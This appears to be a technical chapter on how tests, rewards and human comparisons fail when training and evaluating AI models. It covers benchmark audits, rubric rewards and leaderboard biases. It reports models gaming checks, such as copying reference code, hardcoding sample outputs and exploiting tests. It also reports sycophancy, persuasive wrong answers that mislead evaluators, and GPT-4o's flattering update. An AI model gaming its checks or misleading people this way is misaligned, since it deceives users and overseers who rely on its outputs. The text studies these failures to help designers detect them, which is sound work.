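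SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real bug reports from open-source Python projects. A model has to fix each bug without seeing the tests, which come from the project developers' own fix. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in the tests or the task description for 59.4% of the 138 tasks.

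The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was that the tests accepted only one way of writing the fix. In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that the description left out. For example, one task describes a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests also check the fixes for two other bugs.

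The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked tasks that o3 often failed, and faulty tests are one reason for failing. The 82 faulty tasks make up about 16% of the 500, and the other 362 may contain more. OpenAI also found that the models it tested had seen some of the problems or solutions in training. On one task, GPT-5.2's reasoning included a parameter that the tests required but the task description left out, along with the software version that introduced it. A model that remembers the original fix can therefore pass a faulty test that a better programmer without that memory would fail.

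OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks, in which an automatic filter flagged 286 for closer review. AI agents investigated the flagged tasks, with a researcher making the final decision, and found 200 broken (27.4% of the 731). Software engineers separately reviewed the flagged tasks and found 249 broken (34.1%). Neither review covered the tasks that the filter had passed, so both counts could be too low.

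Both audits concern tests used to measure models, but similar tests often serve as training rewards. If the `get_annotation` test were the reward, training would penalise most correct fixes and reinforce those that happened to use that name. An experienced engineer comparing fixes would avoid this problem, because the engineer could see that both names work.

Developers can catch many of these faults before training by running the tests on work whose quality they already know. For its programming problems, DeepSeek had a model write programs that generated test cases. DeepSeek then threw out any test that failed a known correct solution and selected tests that exposed errors in known incorrect ones. This method works best for contest problems, which come with many past submissions. A new feature in a company's software may have only one known solution, and a test that accepts it may still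 reject every other correct one.

### Passing without solving the problem

Tests can also be too weak. In the SWE-bench Pro audit, engineers chose low coverage, which lets incomplete fixes pass, as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, while the agent review put the figure at 4.1%. Weak tests do the most damage on hard problems. Suppose a check accepts every right answer and also 2% of wrong ones. About 2% of the rewarded answers are wrong if the model is right half the time, but that share rises to 28% if the model is right 5% of the time.

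For example, *Kevin* (2025) trained models to replace a reference program with faster code for graphics cards. In early experiments, smaller models often passed the check by copying the reference program or calling it from their own code. When a model can't write a correct program, such copies are likely to be the only answers that earn a reward. If a group of 16 contains one, GRPO gives it +3.87, the largest adjustment in the earlier table. The researchers switched to a more capable starting model, but it still produced answers that did only the easy part of the job and left the rest to an existing library. They then gave zero reward to any answer that used that library's functions.

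A designer can measure how often this happens by reading a sample of answers. *X-Coder* (2026) inspected 700 programs that its trained model had written for 175 contest problems and found shortcuts in 60 of them (8.6%). Fifty-six of those contained the sample inputs and outputs from the problem statement, and the other four printed a constant or a similarly crude guess. Fifty-nine of the 60 failed all the hidden tests, and the one that passed also contained a correct solution. Shortcuts added almost nothing to the benchmark score because the hidden tests used inputs that the model hadn't seen.

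The same shortcuts could raise the reward in training, where *X-Coder* used the fraction of tests passed as the reward. If three of ten tests expect the output "NO", a program that always prints "NO" gets 0.3, and it would score highest in a group whose other programs all crash. An all-or-nothing reward gives that program zero but also gives no credit to a nearly correct solution. Partial credit also limits the effect of mistaken tests. About 5% of the tests in this study had wrong labels, and one such test shifts the reward only slightly instead of turning a pass into a fail.

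Unclear instructions seem to make shortcuts more likely. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark that measures how often coding agents exploit tests, found that agents did so far more often on ambiguous problems, though it included only nine of these and 145 clear ones. It found no significant change over time. Models can also carry this behaviour over to other tasks. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), models that had learned to exploit a reward on number puzzles also did so on two sets of ordinary coding problems, though less often on the harder set.

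Finally, a reliable test may cover only part of the goal. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) lists several side effects that researchers have found alongside better scores, including poorer calibration, weaker instruction following and fewer cases in which a model declines to answer. The last effect follows from the reward. If a right answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, even a guess with a 5% chance of being right has a higher expected reward than "I don't know". If a wrong answer instead loses $c$ points, guessing has the higher expected reward only when the chance of being right exceeds $c/(1+c)$, which is 75% for a penalty of 3 points.

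### Choosing between answers that pass

Two programs can pass the same tests when one is clear and the other is almost impossible to maintain. A pass-or-fail reward can't tell them apart. Since equal rewards leave the starting odds unchanged, a model that wrote the unclear program nine times as often before training still does so afterwards. (In practice the ratio may drift, but not because of any difference in quality that the tests can detect.)

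A program can check some of these remaining differences, such as how long code takes to run or how many words an answer uses. Comparisons are more useful for qualities such as whether a proof is easy to follow or whether a fix suits the rest of a project. Comparisons between two right answers also become easier to collect as the model improves. A model that solves a problem 95% of the time produces two right answers in about 90% of random pairs, and the annotator can then judge clarity without rewarding a mistake. At 5%, the developer would need 40 attempts on average to get two right answers.

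If a developer adds a reward model's score to the score for correctness, a polished wrong answer can beat a plain right one. If correctness is worth 10 points, this happens whenever the reward model scores the wrong answer more than 10 points above the right one, and the Bradley-Terry fit doesn't limit the gap to 10. It is safer to check correctness first, giving failing answers zero and passing answers 1 plus a small bonus, such as 0 to 0.2 points, based on comparisons with other passing answers.

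Even a small bonus can have a large effect under GRPO, because the algorithm divides each answer's adjustment by the spread of rewards within its group. Suppose all 16 answers pass, and half of them earn a bonus of 0.2. The adjustments are then +1 and −1, the same as if half had been right and half wrong. A bonus of 0.01 would give the same result. If the developer leaves out the division, a bonus of 0.2 produces adjustments of ±0.1, compared with ±0.5 when half the answers are right and half wrong, so the bonus keeps its intended weight.

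The developer also has to decide how much of each answer to compare. In the backtracking experiment, an AI annotator usually preferred the more direct of two correct answers, so comparing full solutions could discourage a model from checking its work. DeepSeek based its helpfulness reward only on the final summary that users read, to interfere less with the reasoning behind it. Its safety reward also covered the reasoning, since harmful content could appear there.

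Sometimes the tests aren't good enough to decide which answers should reach this stage, so people have to judge correctness too. They can still judge it one answer at a time. For GDPval, a benchmark of work tasks written by experts in each field, trained reviewers at OpenAI grade each solution as a whole. OpenAI calls this approach resource-intensive but increasingly necessary. A reviewer who finds two solutions wrong can fail both.

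## What the model learns when comparisons do not fit

Annotators who can't see the quality a designer wants still have to pick a response, so they choose based on features they can see. Training then makes those features more common in the model's responses, whether or not the quality improves.

Suppose half of a model's answers are long and half are short. Only 30% of the long answers are accurate, compared with 70% of the short ones, because long answers make more claims. Annotators pick a long answer over an equally accurate short one 60% of the time. They rarely notice errors, so they pick an accurate answer over an inaccurate one of the same length only 51% of the time. With the penalty setting $\beta$ at 0.1, the exact solution makes 98% of the answers long, and the share of accurate answers falls from 50% to 40%, even though annotators slightly prefer accuracy. The trained model would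 still win 55% of its comparisons with the original.

The same solution gives a general rule. If $g(y)$ measures how much of some feature a response has, then

$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[g]}{d(1/\beta)} = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi}(g, r).$$

Weakening the penalty makes a feature more common if the model's responses with more of that feature tend to score higher, for whatever reason. In the example, the accurate answers start with lower average scores because most of them are short.

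### Optimising past the peak

A learned score can mislead even when every label is correct. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human annotator with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, because human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs, always picking the response it scored higher. The researchers trained smaller reward models on those labels, then optimised a language model against the smaller models' scores. As optimisation continued, the gold score rose and then fell while the learned score kept climbing, a pattern they call overoptimisation.

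They tested reinforcement learning and also best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the language model writes $n$ answers and the reward model picks one. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The gold scores followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b\log d).$$

Each method has its own fitted values of $a$ and $b$, which depend on the reward model's size and training data. (Gao and colleagues call them $\alpha$ and $\beta$, but their $\beta$ is not the penalty.) The gold score peaks at $d = a/(2b)$ for best-of-$n$ and at $d = e^{a/b-1}$ for reinforcement learning.

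For best-of-$n$, the KL divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. With made-up values of $a = 1$ and $b = 0.2$, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when the model writes about 1,400 answers per prompt and falls to 1.16 at 60,000 answers. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula from data up to 1,000 answers and used it to predict results up to 60,000, which is a stronger test than fitting a curve afterwards.

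Random error in the learned scores can't explain the fall. If the learned score is the true score plus independent noise with the same variance, and both are normally distributed, a response with a learned score 2 points above average has an expected true score 1 point above average. Optimisation then raises the true score by half as much as the learned score, but more of it still helps. For the true score to fall, the reward model must be systematically wrong about responses unlike those it was trained on. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model trained only on cases where longer answers were better, which keeps rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

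Larger reward models and more comparisons both raised the gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance. The KL penalty worked like stopping training early, since it didn't improve the gold score at a given distance from the starting policy. The researchers warn that this may depend on their settings. Leaving out the separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score.

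More recent work asks how much optimisation a given dataset can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained newer reward models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on up to 300,000 of its comparisons. The gain in gold score was roughly proportional to

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence the policy may use. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation. It implies that collecting 100,000 comparisons instead of 10,000 raises the largest possible gain by only about 12%. It also means that the allowed divergence should grow with the logarithm of the data, because going further adds no gain and risks overoptimisation. The theory behind the formula treats the true scores of possible responses as independent draws from a bell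 curve, so the good fit is more persuasive than the derivation.

In all these experiments, a model's judgement counts as the truth. Gao and colleagues say that their setting leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people intend. The studies of length, agreement and persuasion below include that mismatch, but the best-known ones used models from 2023 and 2024, which are far weaker than today's.

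### Longer answers

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the improvement from preference training was just extra length. They trained 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models on three datasets: WebGPT, labeled by human comparisons; Stack, labeled by votes on a technical question site; and RLCD, labeled by an automatic procedure. They then grouped answers from before and after training by similar length and measured how much the reward had risen within each group.

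| Dataset | Average length in tokens | Share of reward gain not due to length | Win rate after normal training | Win rate after training on length alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

A token is a word or part of a word. For the last column, the researchers replaced the learned reward with a formula that measured only how close an answer was to a target length. According to a set of AI judges, the resulting models beat the starting model about as often as the normally trained models did.

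Even if the AI judges favour long answers, that can't fully explain the result. On WebGPT, picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave an average of 141 tokens and a win rate of 48%. The model trained on length averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding and encouraged more descriptive answers. If so, some of the extra length was a real improvement.

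The human labels in WebGPT favoured longer answers only slightly, but the reward model's scores correlated with length at 0.72. When the researchers balanced the data so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones, the correlation disappeared, and the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to chance. Another change to reward-model training cut the correlation to 0.35, with accuracy at 62.5%, so a reward model could be as accurate while relying less on length.

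Correcting for length doesn't necessarily prevent overoptimisation. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, adding a length correction to the training objective changed the trade-off between win rate and distance from the starting model, but the win rate still fell with too much training. Not all annotators favour longer answers, either. The Gemini model in the backtracking experiment usually picked the direct answer to a maths problem over a much longer one.

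### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is the tendency of a model to seek people's approval in ways its designer doesn't want, for example by agreeing with a user's mistake. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found it in all five assistants they tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to mistakes on 98% of questions when users challenged its answers. When users suggested a wrong answer but said they weren't sure, accuracy dropped by up to 27%.

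The researchers then looked for a cause in 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's public helpfulness data. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful or better matched the user's views, and a statistical model predicted the annotator's choice from those labels. It was right 71.3% of the time, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Agreeing with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of a win. Truthfulness also helped, and no single feature changed the chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. As in the coin-flip example, strong optimisation would magnify a small advantage like this. At $\beta = 0.1$, a feature that wins 56% of comparisons would go from appearing in 50% of responses to 92%.

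They also tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It preferred a convincing response that agreed with the misconception to a plain correction 95% of the time. That figure overstates the problem, because the plain corrections gave no explanation. When the correction did explain the mistake, the reward model usually preferred it, though it still chose the agreeing response for 45% of the hardest misconceptions. The agreeing responses were also unusually strong, since a reward model had picked each one from 4,096 attempts. Human annotators, who had no internet access, showed a similar pattern and became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. Vanity can't explain their choices, because they weren't the users who held the mistaken beliefs.

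Stronger optimisation against the reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to praise work that the user liked and to repeat the user's mistakes. But when the researchers used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 responses from an earlier model, repeated mistakes became less common. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning started.

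*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) traced sycophancy through 13 published versions of models from five families. Models that had only been pretrained rarely gave up an answer when the user objected, but every version with further training sometimes did. Some of those versions had been trained on demonstrations but not yet on preferences, so comparisons can't be the only cause. When the objection named an alternative answer, most of the further-trained models gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones.

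*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) offers a theory of how preference training amplifies sycophancy, and notes that most evaluations record where it occurs without identifying its cause. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025), Batzner, Stocker and colleagues identify five ways researchers have measured sycophancy and point out that the studies don't test whether people perceive the responses as sycophantic. Changing an answer after an objection can be sensible if the user probably knows better. A designer should therefore test correct and mistaken objections separately, since only giving in to the mistaken ones is clearly a fault.

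### Wrong answers that persuade

Agreeing with a user is only one way to win approval for a wrong answer. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer questions about long stories and to write short programs. In the story task, 35 people had three minutes to judge whether an answer and its supporting argument were right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes per program and could write their own tests. People approved of the models' outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often after the models were trained, but the outputs were hardly any more correct. The table shows how often people accepted wrong outputs.

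| Task and reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general chatbot comparisons | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

On the stories, the trained model defended wrong answers by inventing more convincing evidence and making more consistent arguments. On the programming task, it wrote tangled code that passed the few tests people tried. The students spent slightly longer on these programs than on the earlier ones and still made more mistakes.

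Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious flaws in this experiment's code (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*). During training, the model received only the beginning of each story, which in about 86–88% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model received none of the story, so it could score an argument on how it sounded but not on whether it was true.

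Chandna and colleagues reran the version trained on general chatbot comparisons, with the full stories, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it hadn't improved in the original setup. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories again, it learned little, although its accuracy no longer fell as it had in the replication of the original experiment. These results make the original figures poor evidence about normal training, but they don't show that the trained models stop misleading people, because Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study or rerun the other two versions.

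The flawed experiment still illustrates a more extreme case, in which neither the model nor the reward model could tell which answers were right. Training could therefore only reward how the arguments sounded. This can also happen outside a laboratory if annotators lack the documents they need to check an answer, much as the annotators who saw only an installation log missed hidden errors.

### The GPT-4o update

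OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, the company could see that the update's behaviour was unacceptable and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

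The update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone. One was an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, OpenAI said the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also said that user ratings can favour agreeable responses. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account published a few days earlier, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. The company didn't report an experiment that removed only the thumbs ratings, so their share of the effect is unknown.

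Before release, the update generally did well on automatic evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, and the company released the update because of the positive results. It later called this the wrong decision.

A thumbs-up rates a single response, so this case is evidence about the risks of user approval, not about pairwise comparisons in particular. Users also differ from paid annotators because they are often judging advice about their own lives. Chandna and colleagues, who also distinguish users from annotators, accept that training on user feedback has produced misleading behaviour in real products. But they don't think Wen and colleagues' flawed experiment shows much about how often normal training on annotators' judgements does the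 same.

### Public leaderboards

Developers also use comparisons to show that a model has improved. Chatbot Arena, for example, uses the Bradley-Terry model to turn its users' votes between anonymous responses into ratings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied about 2 million of these votes, covering 243 models, and found that the site let a few companies test many versions privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4.

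Choosing the best of many results inflates a rating even if nobody designs a model for the site. Suppose 27 versions are equally good and each rating has a standard error of 10 points. The highest rating will, on average, be about 20 points too high by chance. The company can avoid this by retesting the chosen version on new votes.

Companies can also train on the site's data, but some have more of it than others. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the data, while 83 models with downloadable weights had together received 29.7%. In a controlled experiment, they increased the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%. Its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from the site's prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Because the test prompts are so similar to the training data, this gain doesn't show how the model would do elsewhere.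 Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard and launched private versions for the study. They also credit the Arena's organisers with filling an important gap.

Style-controlled rankings deal with a different problem, which is that voters may reward length or formatting. They add those features to the Bradley-Terry formula:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\big(s_A - s_B + w\,(\ell_A-\ell_B)\big),$$

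where $s$ is a model's adjusted rating, $\ell$ is the length of its response and $w$ is the effect of length, estimated from all the votes. Suppose model A beats model B 60% of the time and its answers are always 200 words longer. If every extra 100 words adds 0.2 to the log-odds of winning, length explains the whole lead, and the two models get the same adjusted rating.

But the adjustment can only correct for features that someone has measured, so a model that wins by agreeing with voters would keep its advantage. It can also remove a deserved advantage, as when A's extra 200 words contain a safety warning that B leaves out. A style-controlled ranking is therefore most useful alongside the ordinary one, because a large difference between them shows which models' answers to read.

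### Whether a numerical rating would help

These faults can come from the comparison format, the annotator's judgement or the strength of optimisation. One way to tell them apart is to check whether numerical ratings from the same annotator would remove the fault. If an annotator rates two answers 8 out of 10 but usually picks the longer one when forced to choose, the format has turned a tie into a preference for length, and ratings would fix that. If the annotator rates the longer answer 9 and the shorter one 7, and the designer disagrees, the problem is the annotator's judgement. If the longer answer gets 8.1 and the shorter one 8.0, but the trained model nearly always writes long answers, the main cause is strong optimisation of a small difference.

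| Fault | Would a rating from the same annotator remove it? | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Preferring one of two equally wrong answers | Yes, if both get the same low score | Format |
| Missing a compromise strategy that is worth the most overall | Yes, if scores mean the same on every prompt | Format |
| Gold score falling as the learned score rises | No, though ratings may delay it | Strength of optimisation |
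| Accepting a persuasive wrong answer | No | Annotator's judgement |
| GPT-4o's flattery | No, the added signal was already a rating | Users' judgement and its weight in training |

In the third row, the gold model was the annotator and its choices were always right by its own standard, so the failure didn't come from annotation errors. Its exact scores would have given the learned reward model more information, but a model trained on a limited number of scores would still make mistakes on unfamiliar responses.

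Wen and colleagues provide some evidence for the fourth row. Their evaluators rated their confidence in each output on a five-point scale instead of comparing outputs, and they still accepted more wrong outputs after the models were trained. The programming reward didn't use comparisons either. But the researchers used the confidence ratings only to test the models, so the experiment doesn't show what training on those ratings would have done.

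Length bias has no row in the table because its cause isn't settled. WebGPT's annotators may have valued the extra detail or used length to break ties. The HelpSteer ratings were higher for typical text, so a style bias can remain after switching from comparisons to ratings. A designer can check whether it does by having the same annotators both rate and compare a few hundred pairs.

To test for strong optimisation, the designer can save versions of the model during training and measure each one. If an earlier version keeps most of the improvement and has little of the fault, training went too far. This test won't help if the fault was there from the start, as some sycophancy was in Claude 2. To test for the remaining cause, a flawed judge, the designer can replace the judge. Sharma and colleagues had a deliberately sycophantic model write 4,096 responses to each misconception and let a scorer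 pick the best. On the hardest misconceptions, the response picked by Claude 2's reward model was still sycophantic about 75% of the time, compared with about 25% for a scorer that always preferred the truth. Both scorers picked from the same number of responses, so the difference came from the scorer.

### Signs a designer can check

A rising win rate is a warning if an independent measure falls at the same time. In the example of long and short answers, a designer who made only the comparisons would release the less accurate model. With 400 comparisons, the 55% win rate would be about two standard errors above an even split. Checking the accuracy of 200 answers from each model would detect the fall from 50% to 40% with about the same certainty.

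The independent measure should catch errors that the annotators miss. A second reward model trained on the same comparisons could miss the same errors, and so could developers who check the outputs quickly. Wen and colleagues also tried to use the model's internal activity to detect wrong outputs. Their detector was nearly perfect on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but little better than chance on their own model. It is safer to compare outputs with known answers, check citations or give experts enough time to review the work, provided that the model hasn't learned to pass these checks with wrong outputs.

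Gains that disappear when length is controlled are another sign. Suppose short answers score about 0 and long ones about 1, and training raises the share of long answers from 20% to 80% and the average score within each group by 0.05. The overall average rises from 0.20 to 0.85, but only 0.05 of that 0.65 gain, or 8%, is improvement at the same length. If few answers from before and after training are similar in length, the designer can compare the two models again under the same word limit. This also helps show whether the trained model can write a better answer or only a longer one. The limit should suit the task, because a short one may hide real gains on questions that need detail.

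The designer should also check whether a new model wins mostly on unimportant prompts. Suppose it wins 65% of comparisons on casual requests, which make up 80% of the test, but only 30% on medical questions, which make up the rest. Its overall win rate is 58%. If each medical question matters ten times as much as a casual request, the weighted win rate is 40%, and the old model is better. The designer should choose these weights before seeing the results, because afterwards it is easy to pick weights that favour the new model.

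Even a weighted win rate doesn't show how bad each loss was, so someone has to read the losing answers to the most important prompts. A sample of the winning answers is also worth reading, since an answer that fools the annotators counts as a win.

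## Choosing feedback that fits the task

Besides picking the better of two outputs, people can show what they want by writing a good answer themselves, correcting a bad one, marking an answer against a checklist or switching the system off. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats all such feedback as a choice from a set of options. In a comparison, the options are the two outputs. When someone demonstrates a task, the options are all the ways that person could have done it. Pressing a robot's off switch is a choice between stopping it and letting it carry on.

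Each option $c$ stands for some behaviour $\psi(c)$, and people are more likely to choose options whose behaviour has a higher reward:

$$P(c) = \frac{\exp\big(b\,r(\psi(c))\big)}{\sum_{c'} \exp\big(b\,r(\psi(c'))\big)}.$$

The number $b$ measures how reliably people choose the better option. With two outputs and $b = 1$, the choice model is the Bradley-Terry model. With an off switch, the person chooses between what the robot has done so far followed by standing still, and what it was about to do. For praise and punishment, Jeon and colleagues compare the behaviour with what the person expected. The same answer can therefore get a thumbs-up from a user who expected little and a thumbs-down from one who expected more.

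Feedback only gives information about how the options differ. For example, suppose a robot has to cross a room with a rug. If a person compares two paths that both reach the goal and picks the one that avoids the rug, the robot learns that the person prefers to avoid the rug, but not whether reaching the goal matters. A demonstration of the same path also shows that the goal matters, because the person could have stopped anywhere. At best, one comparison rules out half of the possibilities, while a choice among 1,000 options can rule out as many as ten comparisons can.

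A demonstration doesn't show the full set of options the person was choosing from, so the developer has to guess it. Suppose a doctor writes an example answer in five minutes and leaves out the references because there is no time to find them. If the developer assumes this is the best of all possible answers, the model will learn to leave out references. The off switch has a similar problem, since a user who lets an agent keep running may just be away from the screen.

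This way of describing feedback also assumes that people are revealing a reward for single trajectories. Such a reward can't express a goal like "say red half the time", whether it is learned from comparisons, demonstrations or corrections. The table pairs each problem with feedback that suits it better.

| Problem | Feedback that fits | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| The goal is a rate across many outputs | A measured rate, with a correction to the scores | Up to thousands of test prompts |
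| Both outputs are unacceptable | A pass-or-fail mark and a corrected answer | Expert time |
| The deciding facts are hidden or come later | The full log, or feedback after the outcome | Longer reviews, delay and luck |
| Outputs are too long to compare | Separate judgements on the items of a rubric | Hundreds of judgements per long report |
| Goals conflict | A label for each goal and a stated limit | More labels, and someone has to set the limit |
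| Wins hide differences in importance | Prices or scores for a sample of pairs | Extra time, and stated values may be wrong |
| A program can check the answer | A verifiable reward | Writing and auditing the tests |
| People can see a difference but can't define it | Comparisons | Biases such as a taste for length |

Rubrics appear in only one row, but developers also use them when goals conflict or when some criteria matter more than others, because each criterion can have its own weight.

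### How a rubric becomes a reward

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions, each with its own rubric. Other language models wrote the rubrics, usually from a reference answer. They wrote 7.5 items per question on average and labelled each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid.

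One of the questions is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. In the reference answer, a full correction takes 780 milliequivalents, but the recommended starting dose is about 150. The rubric's two essential items are using the right formula and recommending about 150. Three important items cover the explanation, the calculation steps and the patient's data. The rubric also has one optional item and one pitfall about the risks of correcting too fast.

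During training, GPT-4o-mini acts as the judge. In one version of the method, it marks each item as met or not met, and the reward is the weighted share of items met:

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j},$$

where $c_j$ is 1 if the response meets item $j$ and 0 if not. The researchers set the weights by hand at 1.0 for essential items, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoided pitfalls. The weights for the bicarbonate question add up to 5.3.

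Suppose one response meets every item except the recommended dose. It scores 4.3/5.3, or 0.81. A second response gives only the formula, the right dose and the warning about correcting too fast. It scores 2.9/5.3, or 0.55, so training favours the response with the wrong dose. The instructions for writing the rubrics describe a response that misses an essential item as invalid, but a weighted sum can't enforce that. A designer can enforce this rule by giving zero to any response that misses an essential item and using the weights only for the rest.

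In another version of the method, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives the response a single rating from 1 to 10. The designer doesn't have to set numerical weights, but can no longer see how the judge weighed one item against another. This version did best overall in the main experiments.

A model that writes rubrics can also copy mistakes from the question. A chemistry question in the dataset asks how "immulcifiers" affect solubility, apparently meaning emulsifiers, and the rubric gives credit for explaining how "immulcifiers" work. The reference answer says only that boric acid dissolves better in ethanol than in benzene. Only one of the seven rubric items restates this, so the model supplied the other six. Having an expert check a sample of rubrics would catch errors like this and take much less time than having the expert write them all.

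### What the rubric experiments compared

The medical tests used HealthBench, which Arora, Wei and colleagues published in 2025. It contains 5,000 clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. In one experiment, Gunjal and colleagues trained on 3,500 of these conversations and tested on 1,000 others.

| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's rating, no rubric | 23.9% |
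| Judge's rating, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physician-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Adding either a reference answer or a rubric to a plain rating raised the score by about 8 points, and adding both raised it by 12. The researchers describe even their weakest rubric method as significantly better than rating against a reference answer, but the scores were 32.0% and 31.7%. The set-up in the last row also appears to have been used in another of their comparisons, where it scored 37.2%, so gaps of about a point may be noise. Removing the importance labels there raised the score slightly, to 38.8%, which doesn't support the idea that the weights helped.

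None of the baselines was a reward model trained on pairwise comparisons, so the experiment shows that rubrics can improve on a judge's plain ratings, but not that they improve on the standard method of learning from preferences. GPT-4o-mini was also the judge in both training and testing, so a model could score higher by learning what that judge accepts. A separate test on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions, mostly avoids this problem. The best rubric method improved on plain ratings by up to 7% on that test and up to 31% on HealthBench, in relative terms.

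Rubrics may be most useful when the judge is weak. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, they raised the trained model's score from 22.0% to 26.7% on a set of medical questions with model-written rubrics. With a 14-billion-parameter judge from the same family, the score hardly changed (24.9% and 25.0%).

### Why recent systems went back to pairs

Scores for single outputs tend to bunch together. Suppose a judge rates 16 answers from 1 to 10 and gives them all an 8. GRPO, the algorithm that compares each answer with the rest of its group, then gets no training signal. If the judge gives one of them a 9 by mistake, that answer gets an adjustment of +3.87, the same as the only right answer in a group of 16 would get. A judge that sees two answers side by side can pick up differences too small to change a rating.

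*Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) combines pairwise comparison with written criteria. The judge is an unmodified language model, usually Qwen3-235B, which follows a general guideline on how to write rubrics. For each pair, it lists the differences between the two responses, then writes weighted criteria that address them. It scores the pair from −2 to 2 on each criterion, and a program takes the weighted average. If accuracy has a weight of 3 and a score of +1, and tone has a weight of 1 and a score of −2, the average is +0.25 in favour of the first response. In the benchmark tests, the judge sees each pair in both orders, and contradictory verdicts count as "same". Requirements that a program can check, such as a word limit, add or subtract a fixed amount outside the comparison.

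Comparing every pair in a group of 16 responses would take 120 comparisons. The system instead picks one response at random and compares the other 15 with it. The researchers also built a version that uses the same principles to score one response at a time, which lets them isolate the effect of comparing.

| Measure | Conventional reward model | Rubric, single responses | Rubric, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
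| Agreement with labelled pairs, four benchmarks | 84.3 | 86.1 | 89.4 |
| Average of five benchmarks after training | 68.4 | 69.4 | 71.3 |
| Judgemark-v2 alone | 43.8 | 49.4 | 54.4 |
| Average of the other four | 74.6 | 74.4 | 75.6 |

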